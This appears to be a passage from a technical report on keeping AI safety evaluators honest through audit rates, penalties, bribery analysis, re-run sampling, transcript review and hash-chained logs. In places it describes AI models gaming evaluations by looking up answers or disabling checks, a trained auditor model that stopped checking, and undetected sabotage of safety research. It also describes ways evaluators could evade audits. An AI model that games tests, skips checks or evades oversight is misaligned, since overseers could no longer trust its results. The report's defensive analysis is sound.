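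Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studied an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period, for example to detect thefts of nuclear material. If the inspector commits to the random schedule it would have used anyway, it is better off and the other side obeys the law, but only while visits remain. For example, if an inspector has one visit for two periods and the penalty is as large as the gain, the best schedule is to inspect in the first period with probability one third and otherwise save the visit for the second. If the inspector uses the visit in the first period, the other side knows that the second is unprotected. An overseer with a fixed annual number of re-checks should therefore avoid letting evaluators know how many are left.

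The AI conference paper *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* examines how an authority should commit to an audit policy when it has to plan for the worst of several possible outcomes. In one example, half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. Each audit costs 1, and someone who falsely claims the higher payment loses 4 if audited. If the authority audits fewer than a quarter of the higher claims, everyone claims 2. If it audits more than a quarter, everyone tells the truth. At exactly a quarter, applicants who qualify for 1 are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so any mixture of the two is possible. The authority's guaranteed result is 0.25 at that point and nearly 1.875 just above it.

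There is therefore no best audit rate. The authority always gains a little by lowering the rate closer to a quarter, but it loses the guarantee if the rate reaches a quarter. An overseer of evaluators should therefore aim above the threshold. In the running example the threshold is 46.9%, and re-checking 50% instead costs only $1,250 more per evaluation. The higher rate also leaves room for error, since honesty would still be more profitable if the gain from cheating were almost $320,000.

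The paper also proves that higher penalties and cheaper audits never hurt an authority that can commit. When the penalty rises, the authority can lower its audit rate in proportion and save money without changing anyone's behaviour. If the loss were $1.6 million, an overseer could prevent cheating by committing to re-check about a quarter of evaluations. Commitment therefore removes the paradox of the inspection game. The proof assumes that an audit always reveals a false report, and the paper leaves noisy verification to future work.

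Keeping the commitment is harder than announcing it. Once evaluators are honest, every re-check looks like a waste of $40,000, and a new director or a budget cut can end the programme without anyone noticing. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, notes that outsiders can hardly tell whether an authority is following a random audit policy, and may be unable to see whether it puts any effort into its audits. A public lottery would determine which evaluations the overseer has to re-check, but the overseer could still skim the records and declare them sound. Without a credible commitment, some dishonesty returns. *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment* shows this for insurance, where a policyholder does best by exaggerating some of the time if the insurer cannot commit to audits.

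One way to keep a commitment is to delegate it to someone who doesn't benefit from breaking it. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, considered a government that can commit only to the overall features of its tax audits, because the public cannot verify the details. They showed that the government can do as well as under full commitment by delegating audit policy to a manager whose pay depends only on those overall features. A regulator could similarly set up a separate re-checking office with its own protected budget. The office's staff would have no reason to save the money, though they might still work carelessly.

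### Planted faults

Designers of blockchain protocols call the same difficulty the verifier's dilemma. A network pays people to check other people's computations, but if the computations are nearly always right, a checker earns as much by approving everything without checking it. Truebit, a 2017 protocol for outsourcing computation, uses forced errors so that checkers have something to find even when everyone is honest. The protocol occasionally makes the party doing the computation submit a wrong answer, and checkers who report it share a large prize.

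An authority could do the same with AI evaluations by mixing doctored records in with the real ones it sends to its re-checkers. It might delete some failed runs or invent the notes of a transcript review. Suppose it doctors one file in twenty, there is no real cheating, and a re-check catches a fault 80% of the time. A re-check then finds a planted fault with probability 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so the prize must be at least $1 million to cover a $40,000 re-check. On average, the authority still pays the full cost of the re-checking, but the planted faults direct the money to checkers who do the work.

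Re-checkers may learn to recognise the files the authority has doctored, or look only for the kinds of fault it usually plants. The authority also has to keep doctored reports from reaching the public, and anyone who knows which files are doctored could sell the list.

The economist David Rahman proposed a similar contract for workplaces in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). The employer sometimes secretly tells a worker to shirk, and pays the monitor for reporting it. The monitor has to watch the worker to collect the payment. The contract works only if the worker doesn't warn the monitor.

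### Rewards for catches

A simpler remedy is to pay overseers more for each case of cheating they expose. If each catch earned them $1 million instead of $200,000, the equilibrium cheating rate would fall from 25% to 5%. But overseers may accuse honest evaluators to collect the reward, and this risk grows as real cheating becomes rarer. Rewards for outside challengers create the same problem.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse what happens when the verdicts are unreliable. Their players are two language models in training. A solver answers questions and may gain from giving a persuasive wrong answer, and an auditor decides whether to send the answer to a judge, who is sometimes wrong. Honest answers pay when

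audit rate × (chance of condemning a bad answer − chance of condemning a good one) × penalty > gain

This is the honesty condition again, with p_d and p_f each split into an audit rate and an error rate. If the judge in the running example condemned 5% of honest evaluators as well as 80% of cheats, the required re-check rate would rise from 47% to 50%. Agarwal and colleagues also allow for solvers that try to answer correctly but fail, or try to mislead but answer correctly by accident. If each happened 10% of the time, the required rate would be 62.5%.

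The auditor in this model earns its reward whenever the judge condemns an answer, even if the judge is mistaken. At $200,000 per condemnation and a 5% error rate, the equilibrium cheating rate falls from 25% to 20%, but only because wrongful condemnations help to pay for re-checks. Above $800,000 per condemnation, they pay for re-checks entirely. The auditor then re-checks everyone, all the evaluators are honest, and the auditor's rewards all come from the 5% of answers condemned by mistake. This outcome is stable in the model. An honest evaluator would lose an average of $40,000 per job to mistakes, which it would need to recover through its fee.

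Charging overseers for unsuccessful re-checks reduces the temptation but also discourages real checking. In the example with no mistaken verdicts, a $40,000 charge for every re-check that found nothing would raise the cheating rate from 25% to about 42%. A penalty for fabrication avoids this side effect, but someone has to prove the fabrication.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a pair of small language models in these roles. The solver wrote computer programs or declined to answer, and the auditor either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or let the program pass. When the researchers kept one plausible set of rewards fixed throughout, the auditor declined to test 99.7% of the time partway through training. The researchers explain this as an inspection game, in which correct programs had become more common and looking for bugs was no longer worthwhile. That may be only part of the reason,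 since about 60% of the solver's responses to new tasks were still wrong programs at the end of training.

A second version adjusted the rewards during training in response to results. It reduced wrong programs from 62% to 29% of responses on new tasks, partly because the solver declined to answer more often. Each version was run only once. Software tests could also establish whether a program worked, while overseers of AI evaluators rarely have such a clear answer.

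The same paper suggests sending the judge everything the auditor flagged and a random sample of what it approved, so that an auditor cannot hide bad answers by staying silent. This protection is weak when cheating is rare. Suppose 5% of evaluations are dishonest, a senior reviewer examines one approval in five, and the reviewer recognises 80% of bad evaluations. An overseer that skips a $40,000 re-check then has a 0.8% chance of being exposed, so it would need to stand to lose more than $5 million for skipping to be unprofitable. The reviewer would do better to check whether the overseer carried out the re-check, because it can catch a skipped re-check even when the evaluation was honest.

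### Paying evaluators for vigilance

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) applies similar reasoning to private firms that a government pays to audit AI companies. In this report's terms, the auditors are evaluators and the government is their overseer. An auditor can invest in good methods, which catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or save the money and catch nobody. Investing leaves it 1 unit worse off. The government cannot see which choice an auditor made, but the companies can, so a company can choose to behave safely only when it faces a good auditor. The model has 50 auditors and 50 companies, which mostly imitate their most successful peers.

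Bova and colleagues found that a bounty for each unsafe company caught has almost no effect. Companies develop safely when they expect a good auditor, so the good auditor catches none, earns no bounty and cannot recover its investment. Auditors learn to stop investing, and companies return to unsafe development.

The alternative, called vigilant incentives, pays every auditor in advance and takes the payment back if the government discovers an unsafe company that the auditor missed. Good auditing costs 1, so a payment of 1.2 is enough to make it common. Even a small bounty can undermine the scheme, which still worked when bounties made up 10% of the incentive but collapsed at 20%.

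The honesty condition applies here too. The gain from careless work is 1, the loss is the payment of 1.2, and the detection probability is 1, because the government in the model always learns of a missed fault. If it learned of only half of them, the payment would have to exceed 2. The assumption that the government always learns of missed faults is the model's most demanding. A government would need its own way to monitor AI companies, and it may find no evidence of a dangerous capability that no one has yet misused.

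In the model, good auditing also causes what Bova and colleagues call over-regulation. When the risk of disaster is low and cutting corners saves a lot of time, society is better off if companies take the risk, but auditors slow them down anyway. Larger payments deter more unsafe development but also cause more over-regulation. A government regulator that did the inspections itself, with the same 60% detection rate, eliminated unsafe behaviour in the cases where society wanted caution. It also caused much more over-regulation elsewhere because it never stopped inspecting, whereas private auditors stopped investing where they could not deter anyone.

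How much this matters depends on who bears the harm. In the basic version, a disaster hurts only the company that causes it. When Bova and colleagues added harm to outsiders equal to about 20% of the benefits of getting the new technology sooner, over-regulation was no longer an important concern. Serious misuse of an advanced AI system would mostly hurt outsiders, so the second version seems closer to the cases AI evaluators test for. The scheme also worked less well with ten AI companies than with fifty, and the number of companies building the most capable models is closer to ten.

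### Bribes

Bova and colleagues leave out the possibility that companies pay auditors to approve their systems, although they acknowledge that such rewards could outweigh anything a government offers. Jean Tirole's 1986 article on collusion in organisations is the standard treatment of this problem. In his model, a supervisor may find evidence about a worker and report it to the owner, but the worker can pay the supervisor to keep quiet. To prevent this, the owner has to make reporting worth at least as much to the supervisor as the worker would pay to hide the evidence.

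In AI evaluation, the developer is the worker, the evaluator is the supervisor, and the public is the owner. A bribe adds to the gain from cheating. In the inspection game, a modest bribe of $100,000 leads the overseer to raise re-checks from 47% to 62.5% of evaluations, and cheating stays at 25%. But even if the overseer re-checked every evaluation, the expected penalty would be only $640,000, so a bribe of more than $340,000 would make cheating profitable. That is small compared with what an earlier launch could be worth to a large developer.

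Paying evaluators rewards as large as Tirole's condition requires for bad news would be expensive and would tempt them to exaggerate. Penalising the developer is more practical because developers have more to lose. If a false report would gain a developer $2 million but had a 37.5% chance of exposure, the developer would have no reason to pay for it if exposure cost more than about $5.3 million.

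An evaluator can also bribe the overseer. Suppose a re-check has exposed misconduct. Reporting it would cost the evaluator $800,000 and earn the overseer $200,000, so any bribe between those amounts leaves both better off than an honest report would. Doubling the penalty makes the evaluator willing to pay up to $1.6 million, so larger penalties widen the range of bribes that both would accept. Paying the overseer the full $800,000 for each proven case would eliminate that range, but that is also the reward at which, with a 5% error rate, payments for mistakenly condemning honest evaluators cover the cost of re-checking.

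Bova and colleagues argue that a market with many auditors would be harder to capture, because a company would have to collude with most of them. The same may hold for overseers. If two of them re-check an evaluation independently, the evaluator has to bribe both, and a lottery held after the report is finished would leave it little time to do so. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that when several auditors share a job, each may leave the work to the others.

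## How likely a bad evaluation is to be caught

In the inspection game above, a re-check was assumed to expose a cheating evaluator 80% of the time. Whether an overseer can reach that rate depends on how much of the evaluation it examines and how easily it can recognize a fault in what it examines.

### The factors of detection

Four things have to happen before an overseer penalises a cheat. It has to select the evaluation for a re-check, draw at least one bad item (a faked run, for example), recognise the fault in that item, and defend its finding if the evaluator appeals. Drawing and recognising go together in the calculation, because an overseer that draws several items gets several opportunities:

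p_d = chance of selection × chance that the re-check exposes a fault × chance that the finding stands

If a share b of the items is bad, each bad item reveals the fault with probability e, and the overseer draws k items at random, then

chance that the re-check exposes a fault = 1 − (1 − b × e)^k

Suppose an evaluator fakes 10% of its runs. The overseer re-checks half of all evaluations by repeating 20 runs from each, and repeating a faked run exposes it 60% of the time. Each repeated run then has a 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 chance of exposing the evaluator, and the chance that none of the 20 does is 0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.29. If every finding stands, p_d is 0.5 × 0.71 ≈ 0.35. With G at $300,000 and no false penalties, honest work pays better if the evaluator can lose more than about $845,000. If a quarter of findings failed on appeal, that threshold would rise to about $1.13 million.

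The table varies the example, with every finding standing.

| Evaluations selected | Runs repeated in each | Runs faked | Chance that a re-check exposes the fault | p_d | Minimum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10% | 71% | 0.35 | $845,000 |
| 100% | 10 | 10% | 46% | 0.46 | $650,000 |
| 2% | 20 | 10% | 71% | 0.014 | $21 million |
| 50% | 20 | 1 in 200 | 6% | 0.03 | $10 million |

Re-checking every evaluation with 10 runs catches more cheats than re-checking half of them with 20, though both take the same number of repeated runs. Each further run from the same evaluation adds less to the chance of detection, p_d, than the one before, and p_d can never exceed the share of evaluations selected. But an overseer may need days to rebuild the test environment before it can repeat a single run, which limits how many evaluations it can re-check.

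The last row matters for tests of dangerous capabilities, where one successful attack in 200 runs may be the most important finding. An overseer that repeats 20 of those runs, chosen at random, has only a 10% chance of including the one that the evaluator overwrote. If the evaluator deleted the run instead, the overseer can select it only if tamper-evident logs show that it existed.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of sampling on a related problem, whether a scientist trained a model as described. The scientist records a fingerprint of the model's intermediate states on a ledger during training, and a verifier later repeats randomly chosen segments. The verifier detected fabrication at roughly the rate given by 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s is the share of segments fabricated and k is the number checked. By that formula, checking 29 segments catches 95% of runs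 in which a tenth of the segments are fabricated. The full system rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs.

The system also included a statistical screen that checked whether a run's records looked like those of normal training. The screen could not distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that copied genuine statistics. Only repeating the computation caught the fabricated runs. An overseer that only checks whether an evaluator's logs look plausible would have the same weakness. The models in the experiment were tiny by current standards. The formula also holds only if the draws stay secret until the scientist has committed to the run. An evaluator that knew the draws in advance, perhaps from a leaked inspection list, could do only those runs honestly.

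The chance of detection depends far more on the number of items checked than on the share checked. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies spot checks to companies that run or fine-tune models for clients. In its example, 10% of 1,000 blocks of computation have been tampered with, and a client who checks ten blocks, or 1%, has about a 65% chance of detecting it. Checking ten blocks out of a million would work about as well if 10% of them were tampered with, so a long evaluation is no harder to sample than a short one.

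Outsiders can add to an overseer's own checks. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking neural-network computations bought from outside suppliers, counts voluntary challenges as a second way to detect fraud. When checks rarely miss fraud, the probability of detection is roughly the rate of the overseer's checks plus the rate of challenges. If challengers examined a further 10% of evaluations as thoroughly as the overseer does, the 2% in the table would become 12%.

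### The 2% re-run rule

The 2% comes from *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that an independent evaluator re-run 2% of the evaluations that organisations submit. At that rate, even if re-checks never missed anything, the evaluator in the example would be deterred only if it could lose more than $15 million. With the 71% chance that a re-check exposes a bad evaluation, the minimum is $21 million, far more than a small nonprofit has.

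Some evaluators face a higher chance of a re-run than the average. The sample has to cover every submitting organisation at least once per cycle, and the remaining re-runs go mainly to submissions with scores close to the framework's safety cut-offs. If an organisation submits ten evaluations per cycle and cannot predict which one the overseer will re-run, each has at least a 10% chance of selection. This raises p_d to 0.07 and lowers the minimum loss to $4.2 million.

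However, 2% is enough to re-run at least one evaluation from every organisation only if they submit an average of 50 each. If 30 organisations submit ten each, 2% allows six re-runs, and covering every organisation takes 30. Concentrating re-runs on scores near the cut-offs is a good way to catch evaluators who nudge a result just past a cut-off, but it would tend to miss those who fake a comfortable margin.

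If a re-run falls outside the confidence interval in the original report, Raza and colleagues send the disagreement to a governance body. They do not attach a fine to the rule.

### Honest re-runs that disagree

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, two honest evaluators can get different scores from the same test. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports running coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model picks its next word least randomly.

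These figures give a rough estimate of how often the confidence-interval rule would flag honest work. Raza and colleagues calculate the interval by resampling the test items, which does not directly measure how much the score changes from run to run. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested averaged 22.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs. A single run would have an interval of about ±3.7 points, and an honest re-run would fall outside it about 15% of the time. For another agent, which averaged 31.4% with a standard deviation of 1.0 points, an honest re-run would fall outside the interval about 0.4% of the time.

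The evaluator's risk of a false penalty therefore depends partly on which model it tests. Suppose the overseer re-checks half of all evaluations and penalises every disagreement. With the more erratic agent, p_f would be about 0.076. If p_d stayed at 0.35, the minimum loss would rise from $845,000 to about $1.08 million. An honest evaluator with a profit of $200,000 would refuse any job on which it could lose more than about $2.6 million.

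Scores on small tests vary more from run to run. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) evaluated the same model twice on a range of benchmarks, and most pairs of scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points. On a benchmark with only 50 tasks, the difference was about 11 points.

Individual results are even less stable than total scores. In *AgentLens* (2026), the overall scores from five runs of the same agent had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test points changed between pass and fail. An overseer that repeats a successful run once and sees it fail has therefore learned little about whether the evaluator faked the success. The 60% exposure rate in the example would be optimistic for an overseer with no other evidence. Such an overseer would have to repeat each suspicious run many times or find the fault in the records.

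An overseer that ignores small differences between its own score and the evaluator's will miss small frauds. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, and the overseer tolerates differences of up to 4.2 points, so that it wrongly flags about 5% of the honest evaluations it re-runs. If an evaluator shifts its score by 3 points, the overseer catches it only 28% of the time. If the evaluator and the overseer each averaged five runs, the re-check would cost five times as much, but the overseer could lower the tolerance to 1.9 points without flagging more honest work, and it would catch the same fraud 88% of the time.

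Re-scoring saved outputs is much less noisy than running the model again. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Scores from identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the weaker of two agent-model pairings came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time when each was run three times. But when they re-ran finished programs from scratch, the scores matched the originals to within about 0.0002. An overseer could therefore use re-scoring to expose altered scores with few false alarms, but would not detect weak elicitation or missing runs this way.

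### Reading the transcripts

Overseers can also read the record of what the model did, without running it again. The most detailed public guidance on this comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. CAISI looks for cases where a model exploits a loophole in its task, which it calls "evaluation cheating". Overseers can use the same search to expose an evaluator that falsely claims to have screened for loopholes.

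Hamin and Edelman describe CAISI's search of its own past evaluations and give lower bounds on the share of transcripts in which a model succeeded by cheating. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, models found answers online in 0.3% of transcripts. On SWE-bench Verified, models looked up newer versions of the code in 0.1% and disabled checks in 0.2%. The highest figure was 4.8%, on an internal test in which models were supposed to exploit a particular software flaw but crashed the server instead.

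Reading transcripts at random is a poor way to find cases this rare. If 0.3% of transcripts contain a case, a reader who picks 20 has about a 6% chance of picking even one that does, and would need to pick about 1,000 for a 95% chance. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks may not be enough and recommends using language models to help review transcripts.

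CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three reviewer models each receive the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Each reviewer gives every suspected case a confidence from 1 to 10 and cites the relevant messages. CAISI's published figures count cases with an average confidence of at least 5. Reviewers raised false alarms on the hacking puzzles until CAISI gave them the intended solutions, and clearer task rules reduced false alarms further. An overseer that wants a low p_f therefore needs the task materials as well as the transcripts.

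Reading the highest-scoring runs first can also help catch violations. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, agents broke the task's data rules in 10 of 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores. Someone reading 20 runs at random would have had about an even chance of finding any of the ten.

An overseer can also use transcripts to clear an honest evaluator. CAISI learned from other evaluators' posted transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI allowed it. The benchmark's documentation did not specify whether to allow access. An overseer that compared only the scores could have mistaken any resulting gap for misconduct.

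Automated review is not yet reliable enough to justify a penalty on its own. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found real flaws that random manual inspection would probably have missed, but accuracy varied with the benchmark, the type of flaw and the reviewer model. The paper recommends using these tools to direct human review. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a joint guide by evaluators, acknowledges that much current advice rests on informal experiments and anecdotes. Human review has limits too. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors did not distinguish sabotaged from honest research significantly better than chance.

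### Why later harm is poor proof

Because re-checks are expensive and imperfect, an overseer might instead wait and penalise any evaluator that cleared a model which later caused harm. But an honest test can easily miss a rare harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a test finds nothing wrong with a harmful model, which she calls false certification. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000, an honest test of 313 prompts, the size of the StrongREJECT benchmark, finds nothing 73.1% of the time (0.999³¹³ ≈ 0.731). An evaluator needs about 3,000 prompts to bring this below 5%, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100.

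These figures assume that the prompts are independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of similar prompts, which tend to succeed or fail together, so these benchmarks miss harms more often than the formula predicts. The test prompts may also differ from what people ask after release. Kaur points out that a clean test puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in real use unless there is reason to think the two sets of prompts are alike.

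A careless evaluator that ran only 31 prompts and claimed 313 would find nothing 96.9% of the time, compared with 73.1% for one that ran all 313. A missed harm is therefore only weak evidence of carelessness. If one evaluator in ten is careless in this way, learning that an evaluator cleared a model that was harmful at this rate raises the probability that the evaluator was careless only from 10% to about 13%.

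Bad evaluations are easier to catch when the harm is more common. If a model produces a harmful response to 1 in 100 prompts, an honest 313-prompt test finds nothing only about 4% of the time, so a clean report would be suspicious. But the harms that most worry AI evaluators, such as help with a biological weapon, may be much rarer than 1 in 1,000, and nobody has measured their rates well.

### Penalties for outcomes and for conduct

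A penalty triggered by later harm would be a weak deterrent to cheats and would drive away honest evaluators. Suppose one model in ten gives harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and the harm always comes to light. An evaluator that reports every model as clean is penalised for all of the harmful models, so p_d is 0.10. An honest evaluator that runs 313 prompts sees no harmful answer from 73.1% of them and is penalised for those, so p_f is 0.073. With the gain and profit from the running example, the penalty must exceed $11 million to deter a cheat, but an honest evaluator refuses the work if it exceeds about $2.7 million, so no penalty satisfies both conditions.

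Changing the share of dangerous models would not help, because it changes both probabilities by the same factor. In the running example, overseers have to be at least two and a half times as likely to penalise a cheat as to penalise an honest evaluator, but here the ratio is only 1.37. With the same costs, the honest test would need at least 916 prompts to reach the required ratio. Outcome-based penalties could therefore work for large tests and common harms.

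Penalizing an evaluator only for missed harms gives it a reason to call every model dangerous. The evaluator also loses nothing if it skips the work on a model that turns out to be safe.

A conduct-based penalty depends on whether the evaluator did what its report claims. An evaluator that ran 31 prompts and claimed 313 is liable even if the model is harmless, while an evaluator that reported its work accurately is not liable even if the model later causes a disaster. Overseers can still use later harm to choose which evaluations to re-check. If they re-checked every evaluation of a model that went on to cause harm, cheats would be more likely to be re-checked in the cases that matter most, and honest evaluators could show their records.

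Overseers can enforce conduct-based penalties only if reports contain definite claims. Kaur looked for exact counts in nine public documents from AI companies and found just one result that gave both the number of harmful cases and the number of trials. That result, in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, was four flagged prompts out of 328. The model had answered each prompt five times, so a reader cannot work out what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful.

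Kaur proposes a standard form on which evaluators would report how many independent trials they ran, how many gave harmful results, and what they counted as a trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run one independent trial. Evaluators would also report how often the same procedure succeeds on a model known to have the dangerous ability, since a low success rate would reveal weak elicitation. An overseer could then check each entry against the evaluator's records, provided the evaluator had not altered them.

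## Binding the record to the test that was run

Checking a report against the evaluator's records achieves little if the evaluator can rewrite the records first. Audit-trail binding makes such rewriting detectable by linking the test plan, model version, logs and report, so that changing or removing any part later produces a mismatch.

### Hashes, Merkle trees and signatures

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with that hash. An evaluator can therefore publish a file's hash today and hand over the file next year. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to check whether the file has changed. Cryptographers call this a commitment.

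A Merkle tree commits to many files at once. The computer hashes each file, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left.

Suppose an evaluator makes four attack runs and only the third succeeds. Real hashes are very long, and a real hash function is practically impossible to work backwards, but this example uses the three-digit hashes 412, 087, 956 and 230. The evaluator joins two hashes by multiplying the left one by 17 and the right one by 5, adding the results and keeping the last three digits. The first pair gives 439 and the second gives 402. Joining those gives a root of 473, which the evaluator publishes.

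The evaluator then deletes the third run and reports that no attack succeeded. The remaining hashes are 412, 087 and 230. The first two still give 439, 230 has no partner and moves up unchanged, and the root is now 613. An overseer who recalculates the root knows that the records have changed since the evaluator published 473.

The evaluator can also prove that one run belongs to the tree without showing the others. For the third run, it gives the overseer that run's record and the hashes 230 and 439, which are enough to recalculate 473. With a million runs, a proof needs only about 20 hashes.

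A digital signature shows who committed to a record. The evaluator signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this record.

### One evaluation, step by step

Before working with the model, the evaluator registers its plan with an outside body. The plan lists the tests, number of runs, token budget, pass mark, and rules for stopping and for excluding runs. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) require similar registration for audits of discoveries claimed by AI research agents. They also divide the permitted statistical error among the audits in advance. Every audit that starts uses up its share, even if nobody finishes it, so researchers can't keep restarting until one attempt succeeds by luck. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026)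 proposes that a funding agency sign and publish hashes of its approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software, so it can't change the rules retroactively.

The evaluator next publishes a hash of its hidden questions and scoring code. If it hashes each question separately, it should add a long random number to each one first. Otherwise a developer could hash its own guesses and see which ones match.

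Identifying the model is harder. An evaluator with white-box access can hash the weights, but one that can only send prompts has to record the version name the developer provides. Both should also record the system prompt, harness, safeguards and settings, since any of these can change the result.

During testing, the evaluator writes one log entry when a run starts and another when it ends. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, which makes the log a chain. A crashed or abandoned run leaves a start entry with no end entry. The evaluator has to publish the log's root often, perhaps every hour. If it published only one root at the end, it could first delete a successful attack and then calculate the root from the remaining runs.

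One of the audits by Ning and colleagues shows how counting every start can reveal gaps in the results. The researchers had registered 60 pairs of runs for one test but could analyse only 59, and they recorded the result as inconclusive because the audit was incomplete. Without the registered number, a reader would have had no reason to suspect that a pair was missing from the analysis. However, the researchers collected these records themselves, and no independent authority certified them.

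The evaluator signs each root and sends it to an outside log that timestamps it. In its report, the evaluator links every number to the entries behind it, so the overseer can count the 313 runs behind a claim such as "no successful attack in 313 runs". After the evaluator has committed to everything, a public random draw selects the entries it must open for re-checking. The sampling formula in the previous section gives the chance that this sample exposes a fault.

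| Step | Misconduct it exposes | Misconduct it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Register the plan | Moving the pass mark or dropping a benchmark after seeing results | Registering badly chosen tests |
| Publish a hash of the test set | Swapping questions or answers after the runs | Writing questions to suit one model, or leaking them |
| Identify the model version | Testing an early snapshot and reporting on the released product | A developer serving a different model from the one it names |
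| Log every run | Deleting runs, hiding retries | Runs outside the logging system |
| Sign and timestamp | Backdating a record or disowning it later | Signing a false entry |
| Tie claims to log entries | Scores and counts with no runs behind them | Misleading descriptions of correct numbers |
| Open a random sample | Entries that disagree with the transcripts | Faults outside the sample, and forgeries that are consistent throughout |

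An evaluator can also log a successful attack as a failure at the moment it happens. The hashes and signature then preserve a false entry. To expose it, an overseer needs the full transcript or another source for the same event.

Unlogged runs are perhaps the biggest weakness. Suppose an evaluator tries 200 attack tasks from a second account, notes the 50 that the model fails, and registers those 50 as its plan. Its log would be complete, but the result would be worthless. Ning and colleagues recommend using records from the company that serves the model, which could show requests that the evaluator didn't log. In AI evaluation, that company is usually the developer, which may have little reason to challenge a favourable report.

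### PeerBench and TRUST

Two published designs combine these steps with deposits and penalties. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose PeerBench, a platform on which outside contributors write private tests, run them on AI models and score the answers. Contributors and reviewers each put up a deposit. A contributor commits to its test and scoring code before running the test on any model. At least three reviewers then receive a small random sample of the test in a hard-to-copy form, such as images. The reviewers check the sample against the commitment and recalculate the scores. When a test retires, the platform publishes the questions, logs and answers so that anyone can look for misconduct.

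In PeerBench, contributors run the queries and keep the logs. A contributor that records false answers from the start would pass the hash checks, although its scores might look odd beside those of other contributors. Reviewers' reputations depend on how closely their ratings match the consensus, and they can see the ratings others have already given the same test, so a reviewer could earn a good reputation by copying. This is the verifier's dilemma again. Wohnig and colleagues have built a prototype but do not report how often it catches cheating.

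*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for decentralised AI services that includes a four-phase blind evaluation protocol. The sponsor of a test deposits money and submits the encrypted questions with their hash. Developers then register exact model versions, also with a deposit, and lose their score if they withdraw. Several independent computers run each question and record the outputs. Auditors grade the outputs without knowing which model produced them, and the final scores go into a permanent public record. Auditors also commit to their votes before seeing anyone else's, which makes copying harder than in PeerBench.

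Several parties run the model, so no single party controls the log. But Huang and colleagues don't report testing the blind evaluation protocol. The 72.4% accuracy they give for TRUST comes from a different use, checking models' reasoning.

They also prove that, with suitable rewards and penalties, honest auditors profit and malicious ones lose money. The proof defines a malicious auditor as one who always votes wrongly, so it doesn't cover an auditor who guesses. In their numerical example, a correct vote earns 6, and a wrong vote costs 8 if the system penalises it, which happens at most half the time. An honest auditor who is right 70% of the time earns at least 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 per vote. By the same formula, an auditor who tosses a coin earns 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 8 = 1. At that penalty rate, careful work pays better than guessing only if it costs less than 2 per vote.

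### How complete existing records are

*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a metric for whether a log contains enough information to reconstruct the decision behind a safety claim. A program checks the log for twelve kinds of evidence, including the exact model version, the tools and permissions, the raw messages, the identity of the scorer, and any errors and retries. Each counts as 1 if present, 0.5 if partial and 0 if missing, and the score is the average.

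Solozobov applied it to four logs. Two public logs, from a coding agent and a web-research agent, both scored 0.458. A log from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, scored 0.667, and an artificial log written as a well-documented example scored 0.833. Neither public log recorded errors or retries, so an overseer could not have used them to rule out undisclosed retries. None of the three real logs fully identified the model version.

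He also compared two artificial records of the same customer-service exchange. The plain version scored 0.542 and failed a release check that required the scorer's identity. The version with added details about the model and scorer got 0.667 and passed. None of the six records contained everything needed to replay the decision under changed conditions, such as different permissions.

The public logs were never meant to support a safety claim, so their low scores don't reflect badly on whoever recorded them. Solozobov chose the metric's twelve fields alone and hasn't validated them, and the person doing the scoring supplies one of them. The metric measures completeness rather than truth, so a carefully forged log could score very well. An overseer could use it to reject reports that nobody can check, but not to clear an evaluator of misconduct.

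### Stronger proof that a test took place

Signed logs depend on the evaluator for the truth of every entry. Three other methods reduce that dependence.

| Method | What it can establish | Main cost | Who has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
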